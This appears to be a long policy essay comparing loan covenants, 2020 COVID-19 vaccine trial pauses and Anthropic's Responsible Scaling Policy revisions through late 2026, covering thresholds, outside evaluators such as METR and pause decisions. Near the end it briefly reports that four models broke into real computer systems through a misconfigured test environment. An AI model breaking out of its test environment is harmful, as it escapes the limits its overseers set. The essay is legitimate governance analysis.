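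Default and recovery rates are a poor measure of the harm done by dropping the quarterly covenant test. Riskier deals such as buyouts get weaker terms, so their loans might fail more often whatever their terms. Dropping the test also removes one kind of default, because a covenant breach counts as a default even when the firm has paid on time. A lender who no longer gets an early warning may see fewer defaults at first and recover less from the later ones.

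Covenant-lite loans make the effect on investment easier to isolate. They still contain limits, but crossing one leaves the owners in control and imposes restrictions written into the contract. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that investment drops suddenly and significantly when firms cross these limits, contrary to the common belief that these limits give lenders little protection. A manager who bargains for a covenant-lite loan therefore avoids the lender's regular supervision but may hit a more mechanical trigger later, when her firm is in worse shape.

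### Where the comparison with safety breaks down

A covenant works at low cost because the lender knows the business, can answer a waiver request within weeks, and loses money if it answers wrongly. It may not be repaid if it waives a breach when the danger is real, and if it cripples a healthy firm it puts repayment at risk and drives away a customer. The lender can still exploit its position. Bird, Karolyi and Ruchti note in *Estimating the Cost of Control Rights in the Corporate Loan Market* that a breach creates room for transfers of wealth as well as renegotiation. A fee for waiving a harmless breach moves money from the borrower to the lender without reducing their combined wealth.

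Having several lenders makes agreement somewhat harder. A simple majority can usually grant a waiver, but changing the interest rate or the collateral often needs everyone's consent. Roberts and Sufi's loans had 8.6 lenders on average, and the number of lenders had little effect on whether a loan was renegotiated. It may have more effect on what the lenders achieve. In Chava and Roberts's sample, investment fell after a breach by 2.3 per cent of capital with a single lender and by 0.3 per cent with a large group. Chava and Roberts suggest that borrowers with many lenders behave better to begin with. Alternatively, each lender in a large group may have too little at stake to intervene, which would fit the finding in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Creditors Affect Corporate Governance* (2018) that creditors exert more influence when they keep more of the loan. Public bonds, which have many scattered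 holders, have fewer and looser covenants than bank loans, partly because renegotiating them costs more.

Safety triggers pose a harder problem because most of the people at risk are not party to the contract. In the alarm example at high pressure, the firm gains $20 million by continuing past a real danger. Suppose its lender bears $40 million of the $340 million in harm to others, and both know the danger is real. The firm cannot offer enough to cover the lender's loss, so the lender refuses the waiver, which also protects everyone else. If rivals raise the cost of the pause to $110 million, the firm's gain rises to $50 million. It can then pay the lender $45 million, leaving each $5 million better off while outsiders lose $300 million. Competitive pressure thus leads the lender to grant the waiver, even though it is informed, honest and acting in its own interest.

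An insurer that had to pay for all the harm to outsiders would still refuse to waive the trigger at that price, provided it had the money to pay. For a disaster larger than any insurer's assets, a public authority would have to decide whether to waive the trigger. The authority loses nothing when a safe project stands idle, so it has less reason than a lender to lift a false alarm quickly. Unless it had a deadline for deciding and the staff to meet it, a tight trigger could cost nearly as much as one that nobody can waive.

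## Vaccine trials in 2020: safety pauses during a race

Unlike a lender that keeps a healthy borrower waiting for a waiver, the people who decide whether a paused vaccine trial may resume don't risk their own money by delaying. In 2020 they had to decide while several companies were racing to produce a COVID-19 vaccine and the disease was killing thousands of people a day. Two of the leading companies each stopped giving doses after a volunteer in its trial fell ill. Johnson & Johnson was preparing to restart 11 days later. AstraZeneca restarted after 6 days in Britain but only after 47 in the United States.

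### How a company gives up control of its own trial

A phase 3 trial is the last large test before approval, in which tens of thousands of volunteers are randomly assigned to receive either the vaccine or a placebo. The company that runs the trial, called the sponsor, sets out its methods beforehand in a protocol. Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001*, which covers the vaccine it developed with the German company BioNTech, requires the sponsor to get an ethics committee's agreement before changing the study design, except to remove an immediate hazard to volunteers.

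The protocol also sets out when dosing may stop. Johnson & Johnson (2020) explained that its guidelines allow a pause after an unexpected serious adverse event that might be related to the vaccine. A serious adverse event is a death, a hospital admission or something similarly grave, whatever caused it. Someone has to judge what "might be related" means, but the rule would be unworkable without those words, because the trials included many old and chronically ill people, some of whom would have had strokes or died anyway. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician who helped to monitor several of the trials, said in *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards for Trials of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Ellenberg, 2021) that reports of new serious and unexpected outcomes arrived almost every day, so no trial would have finished if each report had stopped one for 11 days.

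Sponsors also fix in advance when they may declare success, because every early look at the results adds another chance of error. If a statistician tests accumulating data five times, each time accepting a 5 per cent risk of error, an ineffective vaccine has about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once. Protocols therefore allow only a few interim analyses, each due after a set number of COVID-19 cases, with stricter standards for the early ones. If the two groups are the same size, a vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which the number of cases is lower among the vaccinated than in the placebo group. The trade journalist Castaneda reported that Pfizer's threshold for success at 92 cases was 62.7 per cent. This corresponds to 25 cases among the vaccinated and 67 in the placebo group.

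The sponsor cannot do this checking itself, because its study team is blinded, meaning it does not know who received the vaccine. A panel of outside experts, called a data and safety monitoring board, does it instead. In *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, Joffe, Babiker and colleagues describe the board on which they served. Its 11 members came from four countries and oversaw the trials of Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and Novavax, all of which had US government funding. The members had no financial ties to any company developing a COVID-19 vaccine, and could receive $200 a meeting. At each meeting, the company first reported on its progress. Its representatives then left, and independent statisticians showed the board the results for each group.

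Formally, this board could only advise a group made up of the company and two government agencies. Pfizer's trial had a separate committee of outsiders, whose recommendations went to Pfizer "for final decision". Pfizer could formally have overruled its committee, but it would have had to justify that decision to the regulator whose authorisation it needed, without having seen the data.

In the delegation models, a board must control a manager who knows more than it does. In a blinded trial, the sponsor knows less than the reviewers because it has agreed not to look at the evidence. It therefore gives up little by letting them judge whether a safety alarm is real, since it could not tell on its own.

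Johnson & Johnson distinguished a study pause, in which the sponsor stops recruitment or dosing, from a regulatory hold, which an authority such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposes. The company said it normally keeps pauses private but discloses any hold on a pivotal trial. Publicity can make a pause more damaging. *Monitoring clinical trials in infectious diseases* reports that news of one pause in 2020 caused considerable confusion about the trial's prospects and about the "secret committee" behind it.

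### Two volunteers fall ill

On 6 September 2020 a standard safety review led to a voluntary pause in all trials of the vaccine that AstraZeneca had developed with the University of Oxford (University of Oxford, 2020). KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause* reported that a woman in the vaccine group of the British trial had fallen ill. Scrip's *AstraZeneca’s Vaccine Trials Cleared To Restart In the US* identified the illness as transverse myelitis, a serious inflammation of the spine. A British committee investigated and advised the country's medicines regulator that the trial was safe to resume, and it restarted on 12 September.

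The New York Times (2020) reported that by the middle of October regulators in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa had also agreed to let trials resume, but American regulators were still examining the evidence. The company's own pause had in effect become a regulator's hold, which lasted until the FDA allowed the US trial to restart on 23 October. AstraZeneca's *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial* states that the FDA had reviewed safety data from trials worldwide, which may account for some of the extra 41 days. The illness had occurred in a trial that the American board did not oversee, and Ellenberg later argued that the board should have access to safety information from AstraZeneca's other trials.

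During AstraZeneca's pause, Pfizer and Moderna kept enrolling for the phase 3 trials they had started in late July, and Johnson & Johnson began its own. Joffe and colleagues report that several hundred volunteers a day joined the trials they monitored. At 300 a day, a rival could enrol about 14,000 people in 47 days, nearly half of a 30,000-person trial. Moderna finished enrolling on 22 October, the day before AstraZeneca's US trial restarted.

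Johnson & Johnson announced its own pause on 12 October, after an unexplained illness in one volunteer. The monitoring board and the company's doctors examined the case. On 23 October Johnson & Johnson said that the board had recommended resuming the trial, and that the company was preparing to do so in the United States after consulting the FDA. Ethics committees still had to approve the restart. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials throughout.

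No clear cause had emerged, and Johnson & Johnson said it had found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. Joffe and colleagues report that the volunteer had received the vaccine and had developed a blood clot in the brain and a shortage of platelets. No other volunteer in the trial had the same problem. After the vaccine went into public use, however, doctors reported more such cases, and US authorities recommended another pause. Vaccinations resumed ten days later, after further review.

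The board's decision to resume in October was still defensible. In the earlier alarm example, it was better to continue a pause after an inconclusive check, but there waiting and working produced the same information. Johnson & Johnson's board could learn whether one clot was a coincidence only through more vaccinations, not through a longer pause. A closely watched trial was a safer place to give those vaccinations than a public campaign.

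### Rules for the whole field

On 8 September, two days after AstraZeneca stopped dosing, the chief executives of nine vaccine companies, including AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer, signed a pledge to seek authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown safety and efficacy by the standards of expert regulators. A US presidential election was due on 3 November, and many scientists feared that politicians would force an early approval. The pledge offered some protection against this, because the FDA could not be pressed to approve a vaccine if no company had applied. But it did not specify a length of follow-up, set a penalty for breaking it, or require the other companies to stop when one paused.

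The FDA specified the length of follow-up on 6 October. It asked for a median of at least two months after the final dose, so that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers would have been observed for that long. KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) reported that the agency also asked for at least five severe cases of the disease in the placebo group. The guidance appeared amid reports that the White House had blocked it. According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), the FDA issued it hours after disclosing some of the same advice in briefing papers for an advisory committee.

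FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". Companies still had good reason to follow the recommendations, because the FDA would also judge their applications. By contrast, the Shuttle's launch constraint was a formal bar, but one manager could lift it alone.

Pfizer had planned its first interim analysis after only 32 cases of COVID-19. This was controversial among medical experts, and other companies planned to wait longer, according to Fortune (2020). After talking to the FDA, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) dropped that analysis and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. There were 94 cases by the time their outside committee met on 8 November, five days after the election.

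The larger number of cases made the estimate of efficacy much more precise. At 32 cases, the vaccine would have passed with about six cases in the vaccinated group and 26 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 77 per cent. That split is consistent with a true efficacy of anywhere from about 43 to 92 per cent. At 94 cases, the split was roughly 8 to 86, an efficacy of about 90 per cent, which is consistent with a true efficacy of 81 to 96 per cent.

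Dropping the early analysis probably did not delay authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech announced the efficacy result on 9 November but still had to wait for the FDA's safety milestone, which they expected to reach in the third week of the month. An earlier result would have brought them publicity sooner, but they still could not have applied until they reached that milestone.

### What the pauses cost the companies

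Many things other than the pauses separated the companies at the finish.

| Company | Phase 3 trial began in the US | Length of pause in the US | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Late July 2020 | None | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Late July 2020 | None | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Late September 2020 | 11 days, plus time to restart | 27 February 2021 |
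| AstraZeneca | End of August 2020 | 47 days | Never |

Johnson & Johnson finished 78 days behind Pfizer. Its pause explains about a seventh of that gap, and its start about eight weeks later explains most of the rest. The binding rule added even less delay than the pause, because the company itself chose to stop dosing, and a faithful manager faced with an unexplained illness would probably have done the same without a rule.

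British regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and AstraZeneca's 28 days later, on 30 December. The six-day pause could account for at most about a fifth of that gap. AstraZeneca's British trial had begun before Pfizer's, but it lost its lead partly because few people in Britain caught the disease that summer, and partly because a measuring error gave some volunteers half a dose and complicated the results.

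The American pause is the best evidence for the managers' complaint. AstraZeneca announced its US results on 22 March 2021. Subtracting the 47-day pause moves that date to early February, about seven weeks after Moderna's authorisation but close to the date of Johnson & Johnson's results. This overstates the effect, because infections rose over the winter and a trial that enrolled earlier would have had to wait longer for its cases. If Britain's decision is a fair guide to what an informed and faithful manager would have done, 41 of the 47 days were delay caused by being bound. Those days came from a slow second review, not from the rule that stopped dosing.

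Companies that were running late also found their trials harder to finish. Ellenberg pointed out that volunteers were becoming eligible for vaccines that regulators had already authorised, so they might drop out or ask which injection they had received. Later trials had fewer older participants. A delay of a few weeks could therefore grow once regulators had authorised a rival's vaccine.

However, the winner could not take the whole market. Fortune reported that Pfizer and BioNTech expected to have only 50 million doses in 2020, enough for 25 million people, which left plenty of demand for other makers. According to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, before the trials ended the US government had also committed more than $18 billion to developing vaccines and buying doses, which reduced the makers' financial risk. Most race models assume a large prize for coming first, but these purchases made it smaller.

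Share prices are a poor measure of the loss from a pause. Johnson & Johnson's shares fell 2.4 per cent in premarket trading the day after it announced its pause (Fortune, *J&J pauses COVID-19 vaccine trial after participant falls ill*, 2020). But investors had also just learned that the vaccine might be dangerous, and that news would have lowered the price even without a pause.

### What waiting cost everyone else

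COVID-19 had killed more than 223,000 people in the United States by the time the two American trials were cleared to resume, according to SBS's *AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson coronavirus vaccine trials to resume in US*. Roll Call reported that President Donald Trump attacked the follow-up rule for making approval before the election harder and called it "Just another political hit job!" Although his motive was open to question, delaying a vaccine during a pandemic does lead to more deaths.

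As a rough calculation, suppose a one-week delay means that ten million elderly people get the vaccine a week later, when each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per week of dying of COVID-19. A vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of those deaths would have saved about 4,500 people in that week. Pfizer waited one to two weeks between its efficacy result and the safety milestone. The loss would be smaller if production limited the pace of vaccination, because the factories kept working during the wait and the stored doses could be used quickly afterwards.

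In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) defended a two-month follow-up period. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves a little time to investigate them. The body's first antibodies peak within about two to four weeks, so the period also gives an early sign of whether protection fades after they begin to decline. The FDA normally requires at least six months of safety follow-up for full approval, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use. Krause and Gruber therefore presented two months as the shortest defensible period and warned that anything less could destroy the scientific credibility of an authorisation.

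Longer follow-up does little to reveal very rare side effects. If a side effect affects 1 person in 100,000, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated volunteers has only an 18 per cent chance of including a case, however long researchers follow them. Johnson & Johnson's trial happened to include a clotting case, but one case was not enough to establish whether the vaccine caused clotting. The follow-up rule was much better suited to problems that are fairly common but take weeks to appear.

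Trust may have mattered more. Suppose that each adult who refuses the vaccine runs an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of dying over the rest of the epidemic. A week's delay that causes 4,500 deaths would then be worthwhile if it persuaded 4.5 million people to accept the vaccine, just under 2 per cent of 250 million adults. A rule that reassured a suspicious public could plausibly have had that effect, but nobody can observe how many people would have refused a vaccine authorised in October.

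### Why most of the pauses were short

The monitoring boards had to decide only whether dosing could continue after a particular illness, not whether the vaccine was safe in general. Timing can sometimes rule out the vaccine as the cause. The New York Times gave the example of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that takes weeks to develop, so a vaccine cannot have caused symptoms that appear on the day of the injection. But Ellenberg said that it is typically difficult or impossible to determine what caused an individual event, which is why a board has to be able to act without proof.

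Access to unblinded data made the question easier for the monitoring board. If a vaccine is harmless and the two groups are the same size, about half of all serious illnesses will occur in people who received the placebo. The board can dismiss those alarms once it looks up which injection the volunteer had, a record the sponsor has agreed not to see. In the earlier example, recognising half of the false alarms cut the average cost by about a third.

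The American board was also ready to work quickly. It met at least weekly, could assemble at short notice, even at weekends, and needed only seven of its 11 members present. Joffe and colleagues say that it faced no interference, although the trials were perhaps the most politicised in history. Its speed could not prevent delays when a regulator had to reach its own conclusion afterwards, as happened with AstraZeneca.

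The board also reduced the differences between competitors' monitoring plans. Some companies had proposed monitoring efficacy continuously after a small number of cases, while others planned only one or two interim analyses. All the plans were statistically valid, but the board recommended the second approach for everyone so that each company would need similar evidence to stop early. The board had no authority over Pfizer, so only the FDA's rule applied to all the companies.

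A pause after an illness stops one company's trial while its competitors keep enrolling. The two-month rule held back every applicant, so no company could overtake another by applying with three weeks of data. Companies therefore had reason to welcome the rule, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) reported that the industry supported it.

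## Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, when AI developers had no equivalent of the FDA, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, a rule that covered only Anthropic. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. That November, it told prospective shareholders that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research very similar to one at which the old policy had required much stronger security.

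### How the trigger worked

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this type of policy an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified protections in place. Anthropic limited the 2023 version to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without an AI model.

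The trigger was a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the existing protections would no longer be enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic had to make it resistant to persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves not working for a state. Anthropic called these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

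Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The alarm example supported the same burden of proof.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes a test of the policy in February 2025. Safety staff warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, rivals were hurrying to present their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful, but a false alarm does a company little harm if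 it can be resolved within a week.

The tests of Claude Opus 4 that spring were less reassuring. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic switched on its stronger ASL-3 safeguards and released the model. The trigger did not lead to a pause because these safeguards were ready.

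### A rule that its author kept revising

Anthropic always meant the text to change. Karnofsky compared early if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to find its faults. He expected companies to explain their commitments poorly at first and revise them later, because rigorous risk management could easily take decades to develop. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they settled open questions.

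Anthropic revised its policy often, and some of the changes loosened it. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had also promised.

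In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. The company reasoned that the danger from weapons came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, a danger that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That reasoning may well be right, but the change took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released the first model that needed the standard.

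A limit does little to constrain a manager who can move it just before she reaches it, even if she has a good reason each time. Anthropic could have avoided this problem and still learned from experience by making each revision take effect only after, say, six months. Its current rules still require it only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. The recommendations are closer to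 the old required safeguards, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new promises are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a set of goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic will grade its own progress toward these goals, which it says are not hard commitments. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and Anthropic has left important material out of the public version.

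A promise to delay survives in Appendix A, which concerns competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
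| Strong evidence shows that a rival has adopted a much better precaution, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments are conditional, and the conditions don't cover the most likely situation. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several developers are close together and one of them can't show that its models are safe. Its rivals seem to be close. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried.

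The burden of proof has also shifted. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

The promise to match careful rivals could still do some good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that slows down only while its rival does gives the rival a reason to stay slow. But one developer has to slow down first and be able to prove that it has. If every developer adopted Appendix A, they could all keep the promise without any of them slowing down.

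Anthropic has since revised version 3 four times. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the commitments in Appendix A. Under it, the company may also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The trust will elect a majority of the company's board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

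Anthropic also changed its thresholds. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May it has covered a model that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says the new wording follows the real danger more closely. The new threshold also looks harder for a model to meet. The company revised its threshold for AI research in April and again in July.

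### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main argument, made in version 3.0, was that the risk to society depends on all developers together, so if a careful one stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. This argument, like Kaplan's claim that restraint by one company would help nobody, is strongest if the danger comes from the most advanced model, whoever builds it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge over a disadvantage it only expected.

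Karnofsky's main argument was that the prospect of a forced pause discouraged honest assessment by putting pressure on staff to judge models as below the thresholds. GovAI also lists this among the company's reasons.

Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough, and that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". This is the usual argument for discretion, and it is especially strong for a technology that changes within months. But Anthropic could have addressed the problem while keeping its promise to pause, either by describing the required safeguards less specifically or by letting an outside body decide whether they were good enough.

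Critics answered that Anthropic's own employees had described the old policy as binding. People who relied on those descriptions when deciding whether to work there, or how hard to press for regulation, had relied on a policy the company could withdraw. The critics also argued that a promise isn't a commitment if the company that made it can rewrite it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy alone, because the board has to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This rule restrains him somewhat, but it doesn't bind Anthropic, because the board is responsible for the same business and faces the same rivals.

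Karnofsky replied that people who proposed such policies had always proposed escape clauses too, so that a careful developer would not have to pause while a reckless one continued. Anthropic's policy contained one before version 3.0. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Critics who treated the pledge as a promise to pause in all circumstances were therefore mistaken.

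However, the reply does not cover the change in who bears the burden of proof. A company with an escape clause has to pause unless it can show that the exception applies, whereas since version 3.0 Anthropic may continue unless somebody can show that Appendix A applies. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must still explain in the Risk Report how its risks compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. Needing approval from its own board would probably not deter a company much when a launch is worth billions.

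### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The new policy had faced its first serious test by late 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses its AI research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

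The policy explains doubling with an example. If a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, its annual gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because overall progress would be no faster.

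Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the acceleration had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

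The policy did not require Anthropic to pause as a result of the finding. The finding brought Anthropic closer to the situation in Appendix A in which it leads the field, since it now expected to have a highly capable model. But for that situation to apply, it would also have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model. Anthropic's remaining duties were to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development comprehensively, and report on both.

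The 2025 policy would probably have required more. It called for ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, and in it Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards before training or releasing one. Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the current threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under the older policy, that uncertainty could have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

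The episode also tests Karnofsky's claim that people report danger more candidly when the report will not stop their work. Nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic reported that it had crossed the threshold, as he would have predicted. The months before the announcement fit his claim less well. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted text and thought the public version understated the acceleration. By METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

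Anthropic may also have had a different reason to be candid in November. It published the finding in its prospectus, where leaving it out would have carried the most risk. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, whereas one that misjudges its own voluntary policy risks mainly its reputation.

METR's review shows that an outsider can usefully check a threshold when the company gives it access to its records. But METR was checking acceleration that had already appeared in the data, whereas the November finding is based on forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

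### The delays Anthropic chose

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. He said the delay would continue if progress was not good enough by January.

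If this delay is the one Anthropic disclosed in October, the November finding can't have triggered it, because the decision came at least two weeks earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that the first version of the prospectus described a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect the company's technology from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats the two announcements as one delay, and the details are consistent with that.

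Anthropic's managers therefore chose to do roughly what the old policy might have required. They delayed a training run to improve protection against theft and reduce the risk of misaligned goals, the two concerns that version 2.2 attached to automated AI research. In January, however, the company had only to satisfy itself before continuing, whereas the old policy would have required it to reach a standard.

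The six-week delay is also hard to reconcile with the company's main argument for version 3.0. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that developers need to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting evaluators in, but it did. If a delay by one company always handed the lead to careless rivals, this one would have been a mistake too. Anthropic evidently believes that a short delay is worthwhile, so its real objection must be to pauses with no end date.

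Another measure in the same announcement did come from a rule written in advance. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety may continue. The rule is a safety trigger because it states a condition and an action, but it is not binding. Amodei calls it an experiment, and the company decides which models count and which research is exempt.

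The 14-day rule probably slows research only slightly. Tech Trenches lists release dates of 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November, 48 days later, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 48 days, the rule would apply less than a third of the time. Researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so if the new model would make them 10 per cent faster, they would lose 1.4 days of progress each time.

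The longest delay came earlier in the year. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. No threshold explains that choice, because Appendix A requires a delay only when a highly capable model is involved, and until November Anthropic was telling investors that it had not designated any of its models as exceeding the threshold.

Managers also reacted to accidents. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises after a misconfigured test environment let four of its models break into real computer systems, a failure that people could recognize without a rule.

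| Decision in 2026 | What produced it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos from February to June | Discretion | The date of release, but not the date the model was ready |
| Finding that the research threshold was met | A written threshold with no pause attached | Earlier data, through METR, but not the forecasts behind the finding |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Discretion | Neither the original start date nor the new one |
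| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capability research | A written rule that Anthropic can change | Whatever Anthropic shows to evaluators inside the company |

Evaluators inside the company could close some of these gaps. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, and Amodei says it has begun working with them. The blogger thezvi praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but writes that the evaluators are not getting the full access that AI companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, the evaluators would not be trigger holders, because they could report that Anthropic had started training early but could not stop it.

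Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants legislation that would slow every developer.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos and postpone pretraining, so any losses came from pausing rather than from being bound. The old pledge provides almost no evidence of what a company loses by being bound, because Anthropic withdrew it before it had stopped a major training run. The week spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest thing to a measurement. The 2026 delays can still help show how much a company loses by pausing in this market, which matters for any future binding trigger.

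Amodei made the most direct claim, writing that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible because leads in this market are short. Hürriyet Daily News reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that downloadable models are only about four months behind those of the leading companies, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about that long. But Amodei was defending his company's record, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured how much of the lead it lost.

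According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors may sue over one they omit. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a slowdown was possible, but it doesn't show how large the slowdown would be.

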